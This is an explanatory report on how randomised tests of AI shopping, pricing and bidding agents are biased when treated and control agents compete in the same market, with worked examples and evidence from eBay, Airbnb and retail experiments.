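# Testing AI shopping, pricing and bidding agents in markets where treated and control agents compete

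## What goes wrong when tested and untested agents share a market?

An AI agent in a market is an AI system that shops, sets prices, negotiates or bids for a person or a firm without waiting for approval of each step. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics essay on how such agents could affect markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect them to spread first where people already hire human go-betweens, as in housing and job search. Companies that build these agents usually use a randomised test, or A/B test, to find out whether a new version is better than the old one. They give the new version to randomly chosen participants, withhold it from the rest, and compare the two groups. The new version is called the treated agent, and the control agent is the old version or no agent at all. The adoption share, p, is the fraction of the market with the treated agent.

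Random assignment works well in medicine, where one patient's blood pressure does not usually depend on which pill another patient takes. But buyers and sellers compete for the same stock, customers and advertising slots, so one participant's gain can be another's loss. A company can randomize correctly and still badly mispredict what will happen once everybody has the new agent.

### Three kinds of agent, three trials

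Shopping agents find and compare products, and some also buy them. According to *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), Amazon's Alexa for Shopping builds carts and makes routine purchases, while Meta's Muse makes purchases with the consumer's approval. But Roberts (2026) reported in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that when Visa sent agents to buy things like televisions and laptops, nearly half the attempts went wrong. That failure rate measures how well agents complete purchases, but it doesn't capture competition between them.

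The closest randomised trials on live shoppers tested agents that work for the seller, which are related to shopping agents but not the same. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites to see no agent, a sales agent called Javo, or the same chat window running a general-purpose model. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 14.9). Tannenbaum is affiliated with the company that makes Javo. Twenty-two of the sites were hotels or holiday rentals, where a room booked by one visitor is no longer available to the next.

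Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGP*, tested a language model that adjusts the daily discount on new products at Tao Factory, a marketplace on Alibaba's Taobao that has full authority over its prices. They randomly assigned about 200,000 products to groups under different pricing systems and ran the test for more than 60 days. Over a 14-day horizon, sales value was 13.21% higher under the new agent than under the platform's older demand model. They checked that the groups matched on exposure, category and price level, which guards against an unlucky draw but not against competition between the groups. If a shopper sees two similar desks, only one with the new agent's discount, and buys the cheaper one, a sale can move from one group to the other.

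Bidding agents compete for advertising slots in automated auctions. *HOBA* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes one that engineers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou built in layers. A language model sets limits on the bids once an hour, a learning algorithm picks one of several bidding programs every two minutes, and the chosen program bids in each auction. In December 2025 the engineers used the agent for 5% of advertisements for a week, then 20% for a week (4,982 campaigns), then all of them. In the 20% week, the conversions it won (sales and other actions the advertiser wants) were worth 8.1% more than the old system's.

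The headline figure in all three trials is a difference in means, which is the treated group's average outcome minus the control group's, expressed here as a percentage.

### What the comparison takes for granted

In a randomised test, each participant *i* has two potential outcomes: Yi(1) with the new agent and Yi(0) without it. Nobody can observe both for the same participant. But random assignment means the treated and control groups differ only by chance, so with enough participants, the control group's average can estimate what the treated group would have averaged without the new agent.

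The control group can serve as a baseline only if the test does not affect it. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) calls this condition the stable unit treatment value assumption: a participant's potential outcomes do not depend on which version anyone else received. *Experimental Design For Causal Inference Through An Optimization Lens* (2024) states the central part, no interference, more exactly. If participant *j* gets the same version under any two assignments, w and w′, of the two versions to *n* participants, then *j*'s outcome is the same under both: Yj(w) = Yj(w′). The idea goes back to the statistician David Cox in 1958, and Donald Rubin formalized the fuller assumption in 1980. The assumption holds in many farm and clinical trials but may fail in marketplaces. When one participant's outcome depends on which version others received, there is interference.

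In an example from Columbia Business School, a holiday-rental platform shows better photographs to half its users. When one of those users books a flat, users with the old photographs have one fewer to choose from, so the better photographs lower bookings in the group that never saw them. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2020) attributes this interference to listings staying occupied for a while after they are booked, which makes each customer's options depend on what earlier customers took. If listings became available again instantly, every customer would see the full range, and a test that randomises customers would have no interference.

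Without the no-interference assumption, each participant has a potential outcome for every possible assignment of the two versions, and with 100 participants there are 2^100 assignments. In a simpler model, a participant's outcome depends only on its own version and on p, the share of the market that has the treated agent. Y1(p) is the average outcome of the treated participants at that share, and Y0(p) is the average outcome of the controls. This model drops some detail (it may matter a great deal to a seller whether its nearest rival has the new agent), but it is enough to show the problem. No interference means that neither Y1(p) nor Y0(p) changes as p changes.

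A company deciding whether to launch an agent usually wants to know the full-rollout effect, Y1(1) − Y0(0), which is the outcome if everyone had the treated agent minus the outcome if nobody had it. Johari, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Interference Matter?*, call this the global treatment effect and note that the platform ordinarily estimates it with the difference in means between the treated and control groups, Y1(p) − Y0(p), where p is the share treated. In any test, p is between 0 and 1, so the two expressions have no term in common.

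### One hundred buyers and fifty items

In a simple example, 100 buyers each want one item, and 50 items are for sale. The new shopping agent's only improvement is that it acts faster. When nobody uses it, 50 of the 100 buyers get an item, so Y0(0) = 0.5.

In a half-and-half test, the 50 treated buyers move first and get 40 items, and the 50 controls get the remaining 10. So Y1(0.5) = 0.8 and Y0(0.5) = 0.2, and the test shows a gain of 0.6 items per buyer. The company therefore gives the agent to everyone. All 100 buyers are now fast, but there are still only 50 items, so Y1(1) = 0.5. The full-rollout effect is zero, which means the entire measured gain was bias.

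In general, the bias is the difference in means minus the full-rollout effect:

bias = [Y1(p) − Y0(p)] − [Y1(1) − Y0(0)]

Regrouping the same four terms gives

bias = [Y1(p) − Y1(1)] + [Y0(0) − Y0(p)]

The bracket with the Y1 terms is a head start, meaning how much better treated buyers do when some rivals are still slow than when everyone is fast. In the example it is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The bracket with the Y0 terms is displacement, the amount the controls lose because others have the new agent. Here it is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Without the agent, each group of 50 buyers would have had 25 items. In the test the controls got 10, so 15 items, or 0.3 per buyer, moved from the controls to the treated buyers. The difference in means includes that transfer twice, because it raises the treated average and lowers the control average.

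A smaller test does not solve this problem. If ten buyers have the agent and all ten get an item, the other 90 share 40 items, or 0.44 each, and the difference in means is 0.56. Displacement falls to only 0.06, because ten fast buyers barely affect the other 90, but the head start grows to 0.5. The controls' outcomes are now close to those in a market without the agent, but the treated buyers' outcomes are further from those in a market where everyone uses it. More stock does solve the problem, because with 100 items every buyer gets one at any adoption share, and displacement and the head start are both zero.

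Speed is a realistic advantage for an agent, at least in simulation. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, customer agents running GPT-4o accepted the first proposal they received every time, and those running Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93.3% of the time. This rewarded sellers who responded quickly. Fast buyers may do equally well when stock is short, but that is an inference.

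Real trials seldom include results at full rollout, but the one at Kuaishou did. Wu and colleagues put the gain in return on advertising spend at 3.0% with 5% of advertisements on the new system, 3.3% with 20% and 3.5% with all of them. If the new agent had only taken conversions from campaigns on the old one, the gain should have disappeared at full rollout, so the 3.5% is some evidence that it did more than that. But full rollout left no concurrent control group. The 3.5% must therefore rest on some other baseline, and late December, when it was measured, may not resemble the weeks before it.

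Johari and colleagues cite field measurements from eBay and Airbnb in which the bias ranges from almost a third of the effect to a factor of two.

### Four quantities a trial might measure

The 0.6 in the example doesn't answer the question about launch, but it correctly measures the private advantage, which is how much better a treated participant does than a control participant in the same market at a given adoption share. A shopper deciding whether to pay for the agent while half the market has it would want this number. In Project Deal, a trading pilot at the AI company Anthropic, people with stronger models had a private advantage over people with weaker ones, who often felt just as satisfied, as Practical Ecommerce reported.

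The effect also differs for bystanders, who never receive the treated agent but trade in a market where others have it. The controls in the half-and-half test are bystanders, and their outcome falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

A count of items isn't enough to calculate the change in total welfare, which is the sum of everyone's gains and losses, including sellers', minus costs. Suppose every buyer values an item equally, prices don't change, and running the agent costs its user 5% of an item's value. At full rollout, the same 50 items sell, but all 100 buyers now pay for speed that no longer gives them an advantage. Welfare therefore falls by 5% of an item's value per buyer.

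| Quantity | Formula | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Private advantage at p = 0.5 | Y1(0.5) − Y0(0.5) | +0.6 items per buyer |
| Full-rollout effect | Y1(1) − Y0(0) | 0 |
| Effect on bystanders at p = 0.5 | Y0(0.5) − Y0(0) | −0.3 items per bystander |
| Change in total welfare at full rollout | all values minus all costs, compared with no agent | −0.05 of an item's value per buyer |

Each buyer still has good reason to adopt, because paying 0.05 is well worth it to avoid being one of the slow ones. But everyone who adopts for this reason ends up slightly poorer than before. Shahidi and colleagues make the same point about job applications. Making it easier to apply helps each applicant, but firms now report receiving several times as many applications as in earlier years.

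Welfare also depends on who gets the items. Suppose half the buyers value an item at £30 and half at £10. Without the agent, each half gets 25 items, worth £1,000 in total. If only the £30 buyers adopt the agent and get 40 of the items, the total rises to £1,300. If only the £10 buyers adopt it and get 40, the total falls to £700. In both cases 50 items sell, and buyers with the agent get an average of 0.6 more items each than buyers without it. A trial that assigns the agent by lottery would miss the difference because both kinds of buyer receive the agent. It would appear later, once people choose whether to use the agent or find that they cannot afford it.

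Welfare measures can also leave out some of the market's participants. Microsoft scored its simulated market by consumer welfare, the value buyers place on what they bought minus the prices they paid. A price cut counts as a pure gain on this measure, even though sellers lose as much as buyers save.

Vaccine researchers met this problem long before platforms did, because a vaccinated person can protect an unvaccinated neighbour. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that this breach of the no-interference assumption gives rise to several of the effects that vaccine trials set out to measure. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* sets out Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran's definitions for trials that randomise groups and then people within groups. Their direct effect compares treated and untreated people in the same group, which matches private advantage.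 Their indirect effect compares untreated people in groups with different coverage, which matches the effect on bystanders. In markets, the indirect effect usually has the opposite sign. Vaccination tends to help the untreated, so a comparison within one group understates what vaccinating everybody would do, whereas competition for scarce items hurts the untreated and makes the same comparison overstate the effect of treating everybody.

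### How one participant's agent reaches another's outcome

Scarce stock is only one route. The others differ in how directly anyone has observed them with AI agents.

- Stock runs down: *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) models a rental platform on which more attractive treated listings fill up sooner and so become less available.
- Prices move for everyone: in theoretical work that *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) reviews, shoppers who delegate to a language model shift gains and losses onto those who do not, because both groups pay the same price.
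- Budgets are finite: *CanniUplift* (2026), on shop coupons for human users, notes that a treated shop's extra sales may be money its customers would have spent in another shop, and an advertiser's budget can leak between old and new bidding agents in the same way.
- Ranking and attention are limited, since a product that rises in the search results pushes another down, and *Unbiased Platform-Level Causal Estimation for Search Systems* (2025) found 5.7% baseline cannibalisation, meaning sales that items take from one another, in its platform data.
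- Rivals react: in the simulations of *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), pricing agents set high prices early and competitors kept theirs up in response.
- Learning data mix: Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, show that when old and new bidding models train on one pooled log of won auctions, each learns from the other's choices, which can lead a company to discard the better model.

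These routes can also make the estimate too low. Suppose sellers each earn £10 a day with the old pricing agent. Half of them switch to a new agent that keeps prices high, and the other half raise their prices part of the way to match. The treated sellers now earn £13 and the controls £12, so the test shows a gain of £1. If every seller used the new agent, each would earn £15, so the full-rollout effect is £5. Head start and displacement are both −£2, because the treated sellers do better once all their rivals are treated, and the controls gain from the treated sellers' high prices. The numbers are invented, and it is an inference that live markets would behave like the simulated ones. If they did, a seller-side test would understate the effect on profits, and neither of its groups would include the shoppers who pay the higher prices.

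## How large has the bias been in real marketplaces?

### The eBay emails

Blake and Coey made the first measurement in *Why Marketplace Experimentation Is Harder than It Seems* (2014) by reanalysing an experiment in which eBay sent marketing emails to one random group of users and withheld them from another. Emailed users who bid often competed with control users in the same auction. Because each auction has one winner, a purchase could shift from a control user to an emailed one without increasing eBay's sales. Basse, Soufiani and Lambert (2016), in *Randomization and The Pernicious Effects of Limited Budgets on Auction Experiments*, call such interference unavoidable when treated and control advertisers bid in the same auction.

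Blake and Coey avoided the problem by comparing auctions instead of people. They kept only auctions in which most bidders belonged to one group, and compared the mostly emailed auctions with the mostly control ones, according to *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (Holtz and Aral, 2020). An auction sells the same number of items whichever bidder wins. By this measure, the comparison between users had exaggerated the effect of the emails by about a factor of two, which later papers usually quote as an overstatement of up to 100%.

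A hypothetical example shows how a test can overstate an effect by a factor of two. Suppose 100 bidders receive an email and 100 controls do not, and each group would win 50 auctions if nobody received it. In the test, the emailed bidders win 53 auctions and the controls win 49, a difference of four. If everyone received the email, each group would win 52, so the full-rollout effect is only two per group. One of the two extra wins in the test estimate comes from displacement, because the controls fall from 50 to 49. The other comes from the emailed bidders' head start over the controls, because they win 53 instead of 52.

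Blake and Coey's method does not remove the bias from interference between auctions, which arises because somebody who loses one auction for a camera can bid in the next. The method also needs a natural unit like the auction, which many marketplaces lack. Holtz and Aral quote the factor of two without a margin of error, so it is more useful as evidence that the problem can be serious than as an estimate for other marketplaces.

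### Two tests side by side at Airbnb

The most careful measurement comes from Airbnb. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) ran an ordinary test and a less biased one at the same time and compared the results. They call this a meta-experiment because they randomised the type of experiment. Two of the five authors work for Airbnb.

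For six days in March 2019, Airbnb changed the guest service fee on 2.6 million long-standing listings, raising it for treated listings and lowering it for control listings. The researchers had already grouped listings into clusters that the same guests tended to look at. They assigned 25% of the clusters, with about 650,000 listings, to an ordinary test that randomized each listing separately, so a flat with the higher fee could appear beside one with the lower fee. They assigned the other 75%, with nearly two million listings in 5,960 clusters, to a test that randomized whole clusters, so all the long-standing listings in a cluster got the same fee change.

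In the ordinary test, the higher fee reduced bookings by 0.345 per listing (standard error 0.013), compared with 0.277 (standard error 0.012) in the cluster test. The researchers multiplied all bookings by an undisclosed constant to protect Airbnb's data, so these aren't real counts, but the constant cancels out of any ratio. The gap of 0.068 is 19.76% of the ordinary estimate, with a 95% interval from roughly 11% to 29%. The ordinary test's estimate of the loss was about a quarter larger than the cluster test's.

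Holtz and colleagues think guests caused the gap. A guest who sees a mixture of fees can switch to a cheaper flat nearby, which moves the booking from the treated group to the control group. Hosts probably contributed little. In the month before the test, only 21.3% of them viewed any rival listing in their own area, and the median host among those viewed three.

### Why 20% is a lower bound

Guests also compare flats in different clusters, so some bookings still moved between treated and control listings in the cluster test. Its estimate of 0.277 is therefore probably still too large.

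The linear model that Holtz and colleagues use makes this exact. The expected outcome of listing *i* is

Yi = αi + βZi + γρi

where αi is the listing's baseline, Zi is 1 if the listing has the higher fee and 0 if it has the lower one, and ρi is the share of its competitors with the higher fee. The direct effect β is negative here, because a higher fee puts guests off. The indirect effect γ is positive, because a listing gains when its competitors become dearer. If every listing moves from the lower fee to the higher one, the effect is β + γ.

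In the ordinary test, treated and control listings have the same share of higher-fee competitors on average, so the γ terms cancel and the difference in means is β. In the cluster test, suppose a fraction c of a listing's competitors are in its own cluster. Those competitors all have the same fee as the listing, while the rest are split evenly between the two fees whichever one the listing has, so the difference in means is β + cγ. The gap between the two tests is therefore cγ, which is smaller than the full bias, γ, unless c is 1.

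Nobody knows c for the live clusters. Holtz and Aral had earlier simulated price cuts on 8,855 Airbnb listings around Miami, where they could compute the true effect, and clustering removed at most 62% of the bias. If the live clusters also removed 62%, which is uncertain because the researchers built the two sets differently, the full bias would be 0.068 / 0.62, or 0.11 bookings. The true loss would then be about 0.235, and the ordinary test would have overstated it by nearly half. The live data also weakly suggest that clustering left some of the bias. It reduced the estimate by 25.9% in areas where the clusters matched guests' browsing well and by 15.0% where they matched it badly, but the difference is not statistically significant.

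The lower bound follows from the experiment's design and doesn't account for sampling error, so the data are still compatible with a true gap of 11% between the two tests.

*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020) gave an earlier, larger estimate of the bias in the same test, 32.60% plus or minus 12.93 points. This matches the "almost a third" that Johari and colleagues cite. The 2020 analysis included newer listings, whose fees never changed. Including these listings diluted the measured effect of the fee to 0.207 bookings in the ordinary test, so a gap of about the same size (0.067) made up a larger share of it. The 2025 figure is better for listings whose fee changed.

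### A test of suggested prices

The preprint also reports a second meta-experiment, which is closer to a trial of a pricing agent. Airbnb has a machine-learning model that suggests a price for each night, and hosts can use it through two tools. With Price Tips, the host has to accept each suggestion by hand. With Smart Pricing, the host sets a minimum and a maximum, and the software changes the price within that range without further approval.

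From 28 September to 31 October 2018, treated listings received generally higher price suggestions from a new version of the model. On nights when Smart Pricing was on and the host's limits did not bind, prices rose by 4% on average. The test covered 4.56 million listings, again with a quarter of the clusters in an ordinary test and the rest in a cluster test.

The ordinary test showed a statistically significant loss of 0.106 bookings per listing, while the cluster test showed a loss of 0.051, which was not significant. A joint analysis put interference at 54.16% of the ordinary estimate, plus or minus 65.05 percentage points. That range runs from below zero to above 100%, so the data are consistent with anything from no bias to the whole effect being bias.

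Millions of listings were not enough because the treatment barely reached most of them. Many hosts ignored the suggestions or had set limits that blocked them. Dropping those hosts would have lost the benefit of randomisation, because hosts who accept suggestions differ from those who don't. So the researchers had to average over everyone assigned to the new model, which is called intention-to-treat analysis. If only a quarter of hosts respond, the average effect is a quarter as large, and detecting it takes sixteen times as many listings because precision improves with the square root of the sample size.

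The smallest interference bias this test had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.114 bookings, which is larger than the entire measured effect. Holtz and colleagues estimate that they would have needed a sample 3.45 times as large, or nearly 16 million listings, at a time when Airbnb put its total at more than five million. The fee test had almost the same number of listings and did detect bias, because every long-standing listing got a different fee whether or not its host paid attention.

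An AI agent with full authority over prices, like the one Alibaba tested at Tao Factory, should not suffer from this dilution, so a similar meta-experiment might well succeed there, though this is an inference. The results could be harder to interpret. The proof that clustering can only reduce the bias applies to treatments that push demand in the same direction for every treated seller, as a fee increase does. A pricing algorithm raises some prices and lowers others, a case Holtz and colleagues leave to future research. For a pricing agent, the gap between the two tests therefore might not be a lower bound on the bias.

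### Simulated estimates, and a common scale

Both Airbnb tests randomised sellers' listings. The estimates for tests that randomise guests come from simulations. In *Search Frictions and the Design of Online Marketplaces*, Fradkin (2015) fitted a model of search and booking to Airbnb's internal data and found that experiments on search algorithms can overstate the true effect by more than 100%. Fradkin's *A Simulation Approach to Designing Digital Matching Platforms* describes a later simulation, also calibrated on Airbnb data, in which a test that shows a quarter of users a better ranking of listings overstates the effect on the share who book by 53%.

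Some papers report the bias as a share of the estimate and others as an overstatement of the true effect, so their numbers are easy to misread side by side. If a share s of the estimate is bias, the estimate overstates the true effect by a fraction s / (1 − s), so a bias of 50% of the estimate is an overstatement of 100%.

| Treatment | Evidence | Bias as a share of the estimate | Overstatement of the effect |
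|---|---|---|---|
| eBay emails (Blake and Coey) | Live test, reanalysed | about 50% | about 100% |
| Airbnb guest fee (Holtz and colleagues, 2025) | Live meta-experiment | at least 20% (interval 11% to 29%) | at least 25% |
| Airbnb price suggestions (Holtz and colleagues, 2020) | Live meta-experiment | 54% (interval −11% to 119%) | 118%, not significant |
| Airbnb search ranking, a quarter of users treated (Fradkin's later simulation) | Simulation | 35% | 53% |

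The fee test is the only one that was run in a live market, was designed to measure the bias, and produced an interval that excludes zero. Its estimate is also the smallest in the table, partly because it leaves out any bias not captured by the clusters.

### Substitutes and scarcity

Two products interfere when a buyer would take one in place of the other. In *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace*, which covers eBay's test of price guidance for sellers, Wang expected buyers to move from control sellers to treated sellers with lower prices. This would look like a gain in the test but add nothing to eBay's sales. eBay therefore randomised whole product categories instead of sellers, because a buyer who wants a phone won't settle for shoes. Very narrow categories would not have helped, because people switch easily between an iPhone 8 and an iPhone 8 Plus.

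The bias also depends on what is scarce and who is being tested. A test on shoppers is most biased when stock is short, because shoppers compete for stock, while a test on sellers is most biased when shoppers are few, because sellers compete for them. In a test on sellers, for example, raising the fee on one flat shifts few bookings if every flat in town will fill up anyway, but if the town is half empty, guests can all pick the cheaper flats.

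Airbnb's fee test only weakly supports this. Holtz and colleagues split the listings by the number of searches per available night in their area. Bias made up 28.65% of the estimate (plus or minus 14.91 points) where guests were scarce and 12.05% (plus or minus 11.55) where listings were scarce. The difference is not statistically significant. The preprint measured scarcity differently and found the same order but quite different values, 15% where guests were scarce and −27% where listings were scarce. The negative value means that the ordinary test understated the loss. Neither of the preprint's values was distinguishable from zero.

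### What AI agents might change

The buyers in all these live tests were people, and so were most of the sellers who set prices. Applying the results to markets full of AI agents is an inference, and there are reasons to expect a larger bias there as well as reasons to expect a smaller one.

Speed is the clearest difference on the selling side. Most Airbnb hosts never looked at a rival's page in the month before the fee test, so they could hardly react to rivals' prices within six days. Software can check rivals' prices all day. Wang already worried that the effect of eBay's price guidance would spill over to human sellers in the control group who watch their competitors. If control agents match every price change within minutes, the test could show almost no effect even though prices across the market have moved.

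A shopping agent that can compare every flat in a city treats more of them as substitutes than a guest who looks at one page of results. Bookings would then move more easily between treated and control listings, and also between clusters, so clustering would remove less of the bias. But agents may not search that widely, since those in Microsoft's simulated market mostly took the first offer they received.

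Similar choices could also create scarcity in a market with plenty of stock. Suppose 100 buyers are choosing among 100 flats, and their agents all run on the same model and rank the same ten flats first. Those ten flats are then scarce, like the 50 items in the earlier example. If half the buyers test a faster version, those 50 take all ten. They get an average of 0.2 more top flats each than control buyers, but this gain disappears at full rollout. Human guests disagree more about which flat is best, so they spread out more and this bias is smaller.

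## Can the bias lead to the wrong launch decision?

An exaggerated estimate does little harm if a company only wants to know whether a new agent beats the old one. If a test shows a gain of 4% and the true gain is 2%, launching the agent is still the right decision. The company makes the wrong decision when the estimate and the full-rollout effect have opposite signs, which can happen in price tests.

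### A price rise that looks like a loss

Suppose a retailer sells two groups of similar products, sets every price itself and has no costs, so its profit is price times sales. Each group's sales are

100 − 4 × (own price) + 2 × (other group's price)

Every price is currently £20, and the retailer wants to know whether a pricing agent that charges £21 would earn more. When one group's price rises by £1, that group loses four sales. Two of those customers buy from the other group instead, and two buy nothing.

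| Situation | Price | Sales per group | Profit per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every product at the old price | £20 | 60 | £1,200 |
| Every product at the new price | £21 | 58 | £1,218 |
| Half-and-half test, treated group | £21 | 56 | £1,176 |
| Half-and-half test, control group | £20 | 62 | £1,240 |

The full-rollout effect is a gain of £18 per group, but the test shows a loss of £64. The treated group earns £42 less in the test than it would at full rollout, because its customers can still find similar products at the old price. The control group earns £40 more than before, because it picks up some of those customers. So the head start is −£42, displacement is −£40, and the total bias is −£82.

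A price cut produces the opposite error. If the agent charges £19, the test shows a gain of £56 (£1,216 against £1,160), but profit falls by £22 to £1,178 at full rollout. Judging from the model, the same error is possible in the Tao Factory trial, where the agent adjusts discounts, but the trial's comparison between products cannot show whether it happened.

### Where the sign flips

Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023), in *Price Experimentation and Interference*, prove a general result for small price changes. Let x0 be the control price and x1 the treated price. D0(x0, x1) and D1(x0, x1) are the average sales of control and treated products, and D(x) is average sales when everything costs x. Since D(x) = D1(x, x), a price rise across the whole market changes sales at the rate

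∂D1/∂x0 + ∂D1/∂x1

The test raises only the treated price, so the difference in means captures

∂D1/∂x1 − ∂D0/∂x1

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the amount by which the test understates the full-rollout effect:

∂D1/∂x0 + ∂D0/∂x1

Both terms are cross-effects, the effect of one group's price on the other group's sales. They are positive when the products are substitutes. For profit, they are multiplied by the margin (price minus cost). In the example, they add up to 2 + 2 = 4 sales and the margin is £20, so the test understates the effect on profit by £80 for each £1 of price rise. The table gives £82 because this calculation is exact only for very small price changes.

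The same reasoning gives the range of prices where the test gets the sign wrong. When both groups charge x, each earns x(100 − 2x), and raising both prices slightly changes this at the rate 100 − 4x. That is positive below £25, so £25 is the best price. In the test, only the treated group raises its price. Each extra £1 brings in more revenue on its 100 − 2x sales, but widens the gap between the groups' sales by six (four lost by the treated group and two gained by the controls). The measured rate is therefore 100 − 2x − 6x, or 100 − 8x, which is positive only below £12.50. Between £12.50 and £25, the retailer should raise its prices, but the test suggests cutting them.

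The test always understates the benefit of a higher price, so a result in favour of a small price rise has the right sign, but a result in favour of a cut may not. A retailer that kept following such tests would end up charging £12.50. Its customers would be better off, but its profit would be £937.50 per group, a quarter less than the £1,250 it could make at £25.

Johari and colleagues suggest that companies may ignore many of these wrong-signed results because they are not statistically significant. That would not help much in this example, because the bias remains near the best price, where the true effect approaches zero. At £24, raising the price by £1 would add £2 of profit per group, yet the test would show a loss of £96.

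They also model a booking platform with a limited number of listings. At every balance of supply and demand, the test gets the sign wrong over a range of prices that ends at the best price. This happens whether the test randomises customers or listings, and treating a smaller share of the market does not narrow the range. In their numerical examples, a platform that relied on repeated tests would earn over 4% less than the maximum in a balanced market, and 20% to 40% less in very unbalanced ones.

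The theorem assumes that sales respond smoothly to price, which rules out customers who would all switch products to save a penny. A shopping agent that always buys the cheapest of several identical items would do exactly that. The model also has one firm setting all the prices, so it excludes rivals that run price experiments at the same time.

### Correcting an equal split

Johari and colleagues show how to remove the bias without changing the experiment when exactly half the products are in each group. The two groups are then symmetric, so the two cross-effects are equal and the retailer needs to measure only one. It can measure the cross-effect on the control group, whose own prices have not changed, by comparing that group's sales before and during the test.

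In the example, the control group's sales rise from 60 to 62, and the two extra sales are worth £40. Adding twice that amount to the test's estimate gives −£64 + £80 = £16, close to the true £18. The remaining £2 gap comes from the size of the price change, and would be only 2p if the price rose by 10p.

The correction depends on the market staying the same. Suppose each group's demand falls by two sales, or about 3%, during the test because of the season. The control group then sells 60, as it did before, so the retailer concludes that there was no interference and makes no correction. The test shows a loss of £66, although the higher price would still add £16.

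It also relies on the control group alone to estimate the bias, which makes the result noisier. If old pricing agents in the control group respond to other prices, the control price is no longer fixed, and the before-and-after comparison mixes two effects. This second problem is an inference, since the model has no agents that respond.

### How likely is a reversal in practice?

To see whether this could happen in a real market, Johari and colleagues used published estimates of hosts' costs and guests' sensitivity to price for four classes of Airbnb listing in ten American cities. They did not run an experiment. For an equal split, the sign flips when

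2e ≥ x/(x − c) + ε ≥ 0

where x is the price and c the cost. The own-price elasticity, ε, is the percentage change in bookings when all prices rise by 1%. The cross-price elasticity, e, is the percentage change in control bookings when only treated prices rise by 1%.

For economy listings in Boston, c is $81.40 and ε is −2.33, so the best price is about $143 if ε stays constant. If e is 2, roughly the same size as the own-price elasticity, the sign flips at any price between about $97 and $143. Johari and colleagues found similar ranges in every city. But the published estimates included neither prices nor e, so the researchers could only show that a reversal was plausible over a wide range of values.

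Holtz and colleagues measured a bias in Airbnb's fee test that suggests e is much smaller than 2. If the bias is 20% of the estimate, e is about 0.3, and the range for Boston shrinks to $124–$143. This inference is rough because the fee test covered different listings and its 20% was a lower bound. A host charging $130, 9% below the best price, would still be inside the range.

Retail price tests also have large biases. Roemheld and Rao (2024), in *Interference Produces False-Positive Pricing Experiments*, compared two ways of testing the same price treatment at a large European online retailer. When they randomised individual articles, the effect on an undisclosed commercial measure was 61% in one country and 62% in another. When they randomised clusters of similar articles, it was 41% (plus or minus 5 points) and 35% (plus or minus 8). The effects had the same sign under both methods, but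 the article-level estimates were 50% and 77% higher than the clustered ones. The experiments ran one after the other, so changes in the market may account for some of the gap.

Some bias remained even with clusters, because one in three customers still looked at products from both groups. Roemheld and Rao, who work at the fashion retailer Zalando, warn that some improvements from pricing algorithms may disappear after launch.

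Randomising customers would avoid the problem if stock were unlimited, because each customer would see only one set of prices. Retailers avoid this for legal and public relations reasons, so they often use the more biased design instead. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) cites Amazon, which had to apologise and pay refunds after customers objected to a DVD price experiment in 2000.

### When the ordinary test is safe

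*When Does Interference Matter?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about tests that randomise customers and count bookings. Johari and colleagues find that, for many treatments, a company deciding whether to launch is better off not correcting the bias.

The model has K identical listings. Customers arrive at random and are less likely to book when more listings are occupied, and each occupied listing becomes free again after a while. The result applies to treatments that move the average booking probability in the same direction regardless of how many listings are occupied. For example, a new version that makes booking more likely when the market is empty must not make it less likely when the market is nearly full.

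A false positive occurs when a test finds an effect but the full-rollout effect is zero. With a same-direction treatment, the full-rollout effect can be zero only if the treatment changes nothing, because increasing the booking probability in any state of the market would raise total bookings. The false positive rate is therefore how often the test finds an effect when both groups have identical versions, which companies call an A/A test.

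Customers in an A/A test still compete for the same listings. But chance decides who is in which group, so on average two customers in the same group are no more closely correlated than two customers in different groups. The variance of the difference in means is

(1/N1 + 1/N0)(V − C)

where N1 and N0 are the group sizes, V is the variance of one customer's outcome and C is the average covariance between two customers. The usual formula ignores correlation, yet its expected value is exactly the same, because shared ups and downs also reduce the spread within each group. A company that accepts a 5% risk of a false positive therefore gets about 5% in a large test.

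The ordinary test also has more power, meaning a better chance of detecting a real effect. This is because interference exaggerates the effect, and because unbiased estimates from the same data are extremely noisy. An unbiased estimate requires information about how the market would behave if everyone had the treatment and if nobody had it. A half-and-half test keeps the market between those two states, so it rarely reaches either. Johari and colleagues prove that the variance of any unbiased estimator from such a test grows exponentially with the number of listings, while the ordinary estimate's variance stays bounded.

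In an example market of 200 listings, the treatment raises the share of customers who book from 33.2% to 35.4%. As the number of customers grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the chance of missing this effect falls faster with the ordinary test than with the best unbiased estimator. The researchers suspect that other experimental designs would face the same problem but have not proved it.

These findings are compatible with the price theorem because they concern profit, while the theorem concerns bookings. A higher price reduces bookings in every state of the market, so it is a same-direction treatment for bookings. Even the retailer's test showed the correct direction for sales, which were 56 against 62 in the test and 58 against 60 at full rollout. Profit is different because a higher price raises the margin but reduces sales, and the test exaggerates only the lost sales.

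### When the direction depends on the state

The guarantee fails for a treatment that helps when the market is empty and hurts when it is busy. Johari and colleagues construct an example with 100 listings in which control customers book with probability 0.5 whenever a listing is free. Treated customers book with probability 0.6 if no more than one listing is occupied, and 0.1 otherwise.

If everyone has the treatment, two or more listings are occupied 20% of the time. The average booking probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as without the treatment, so the full-rollout effect is zero. In a half-and-half test, control customers keep booking when treated customers would hold back, so two or more listings are occupied about 22% of the time. The treated group's average booking probability drops to 0.491, and the test shows a loss of 0.009.

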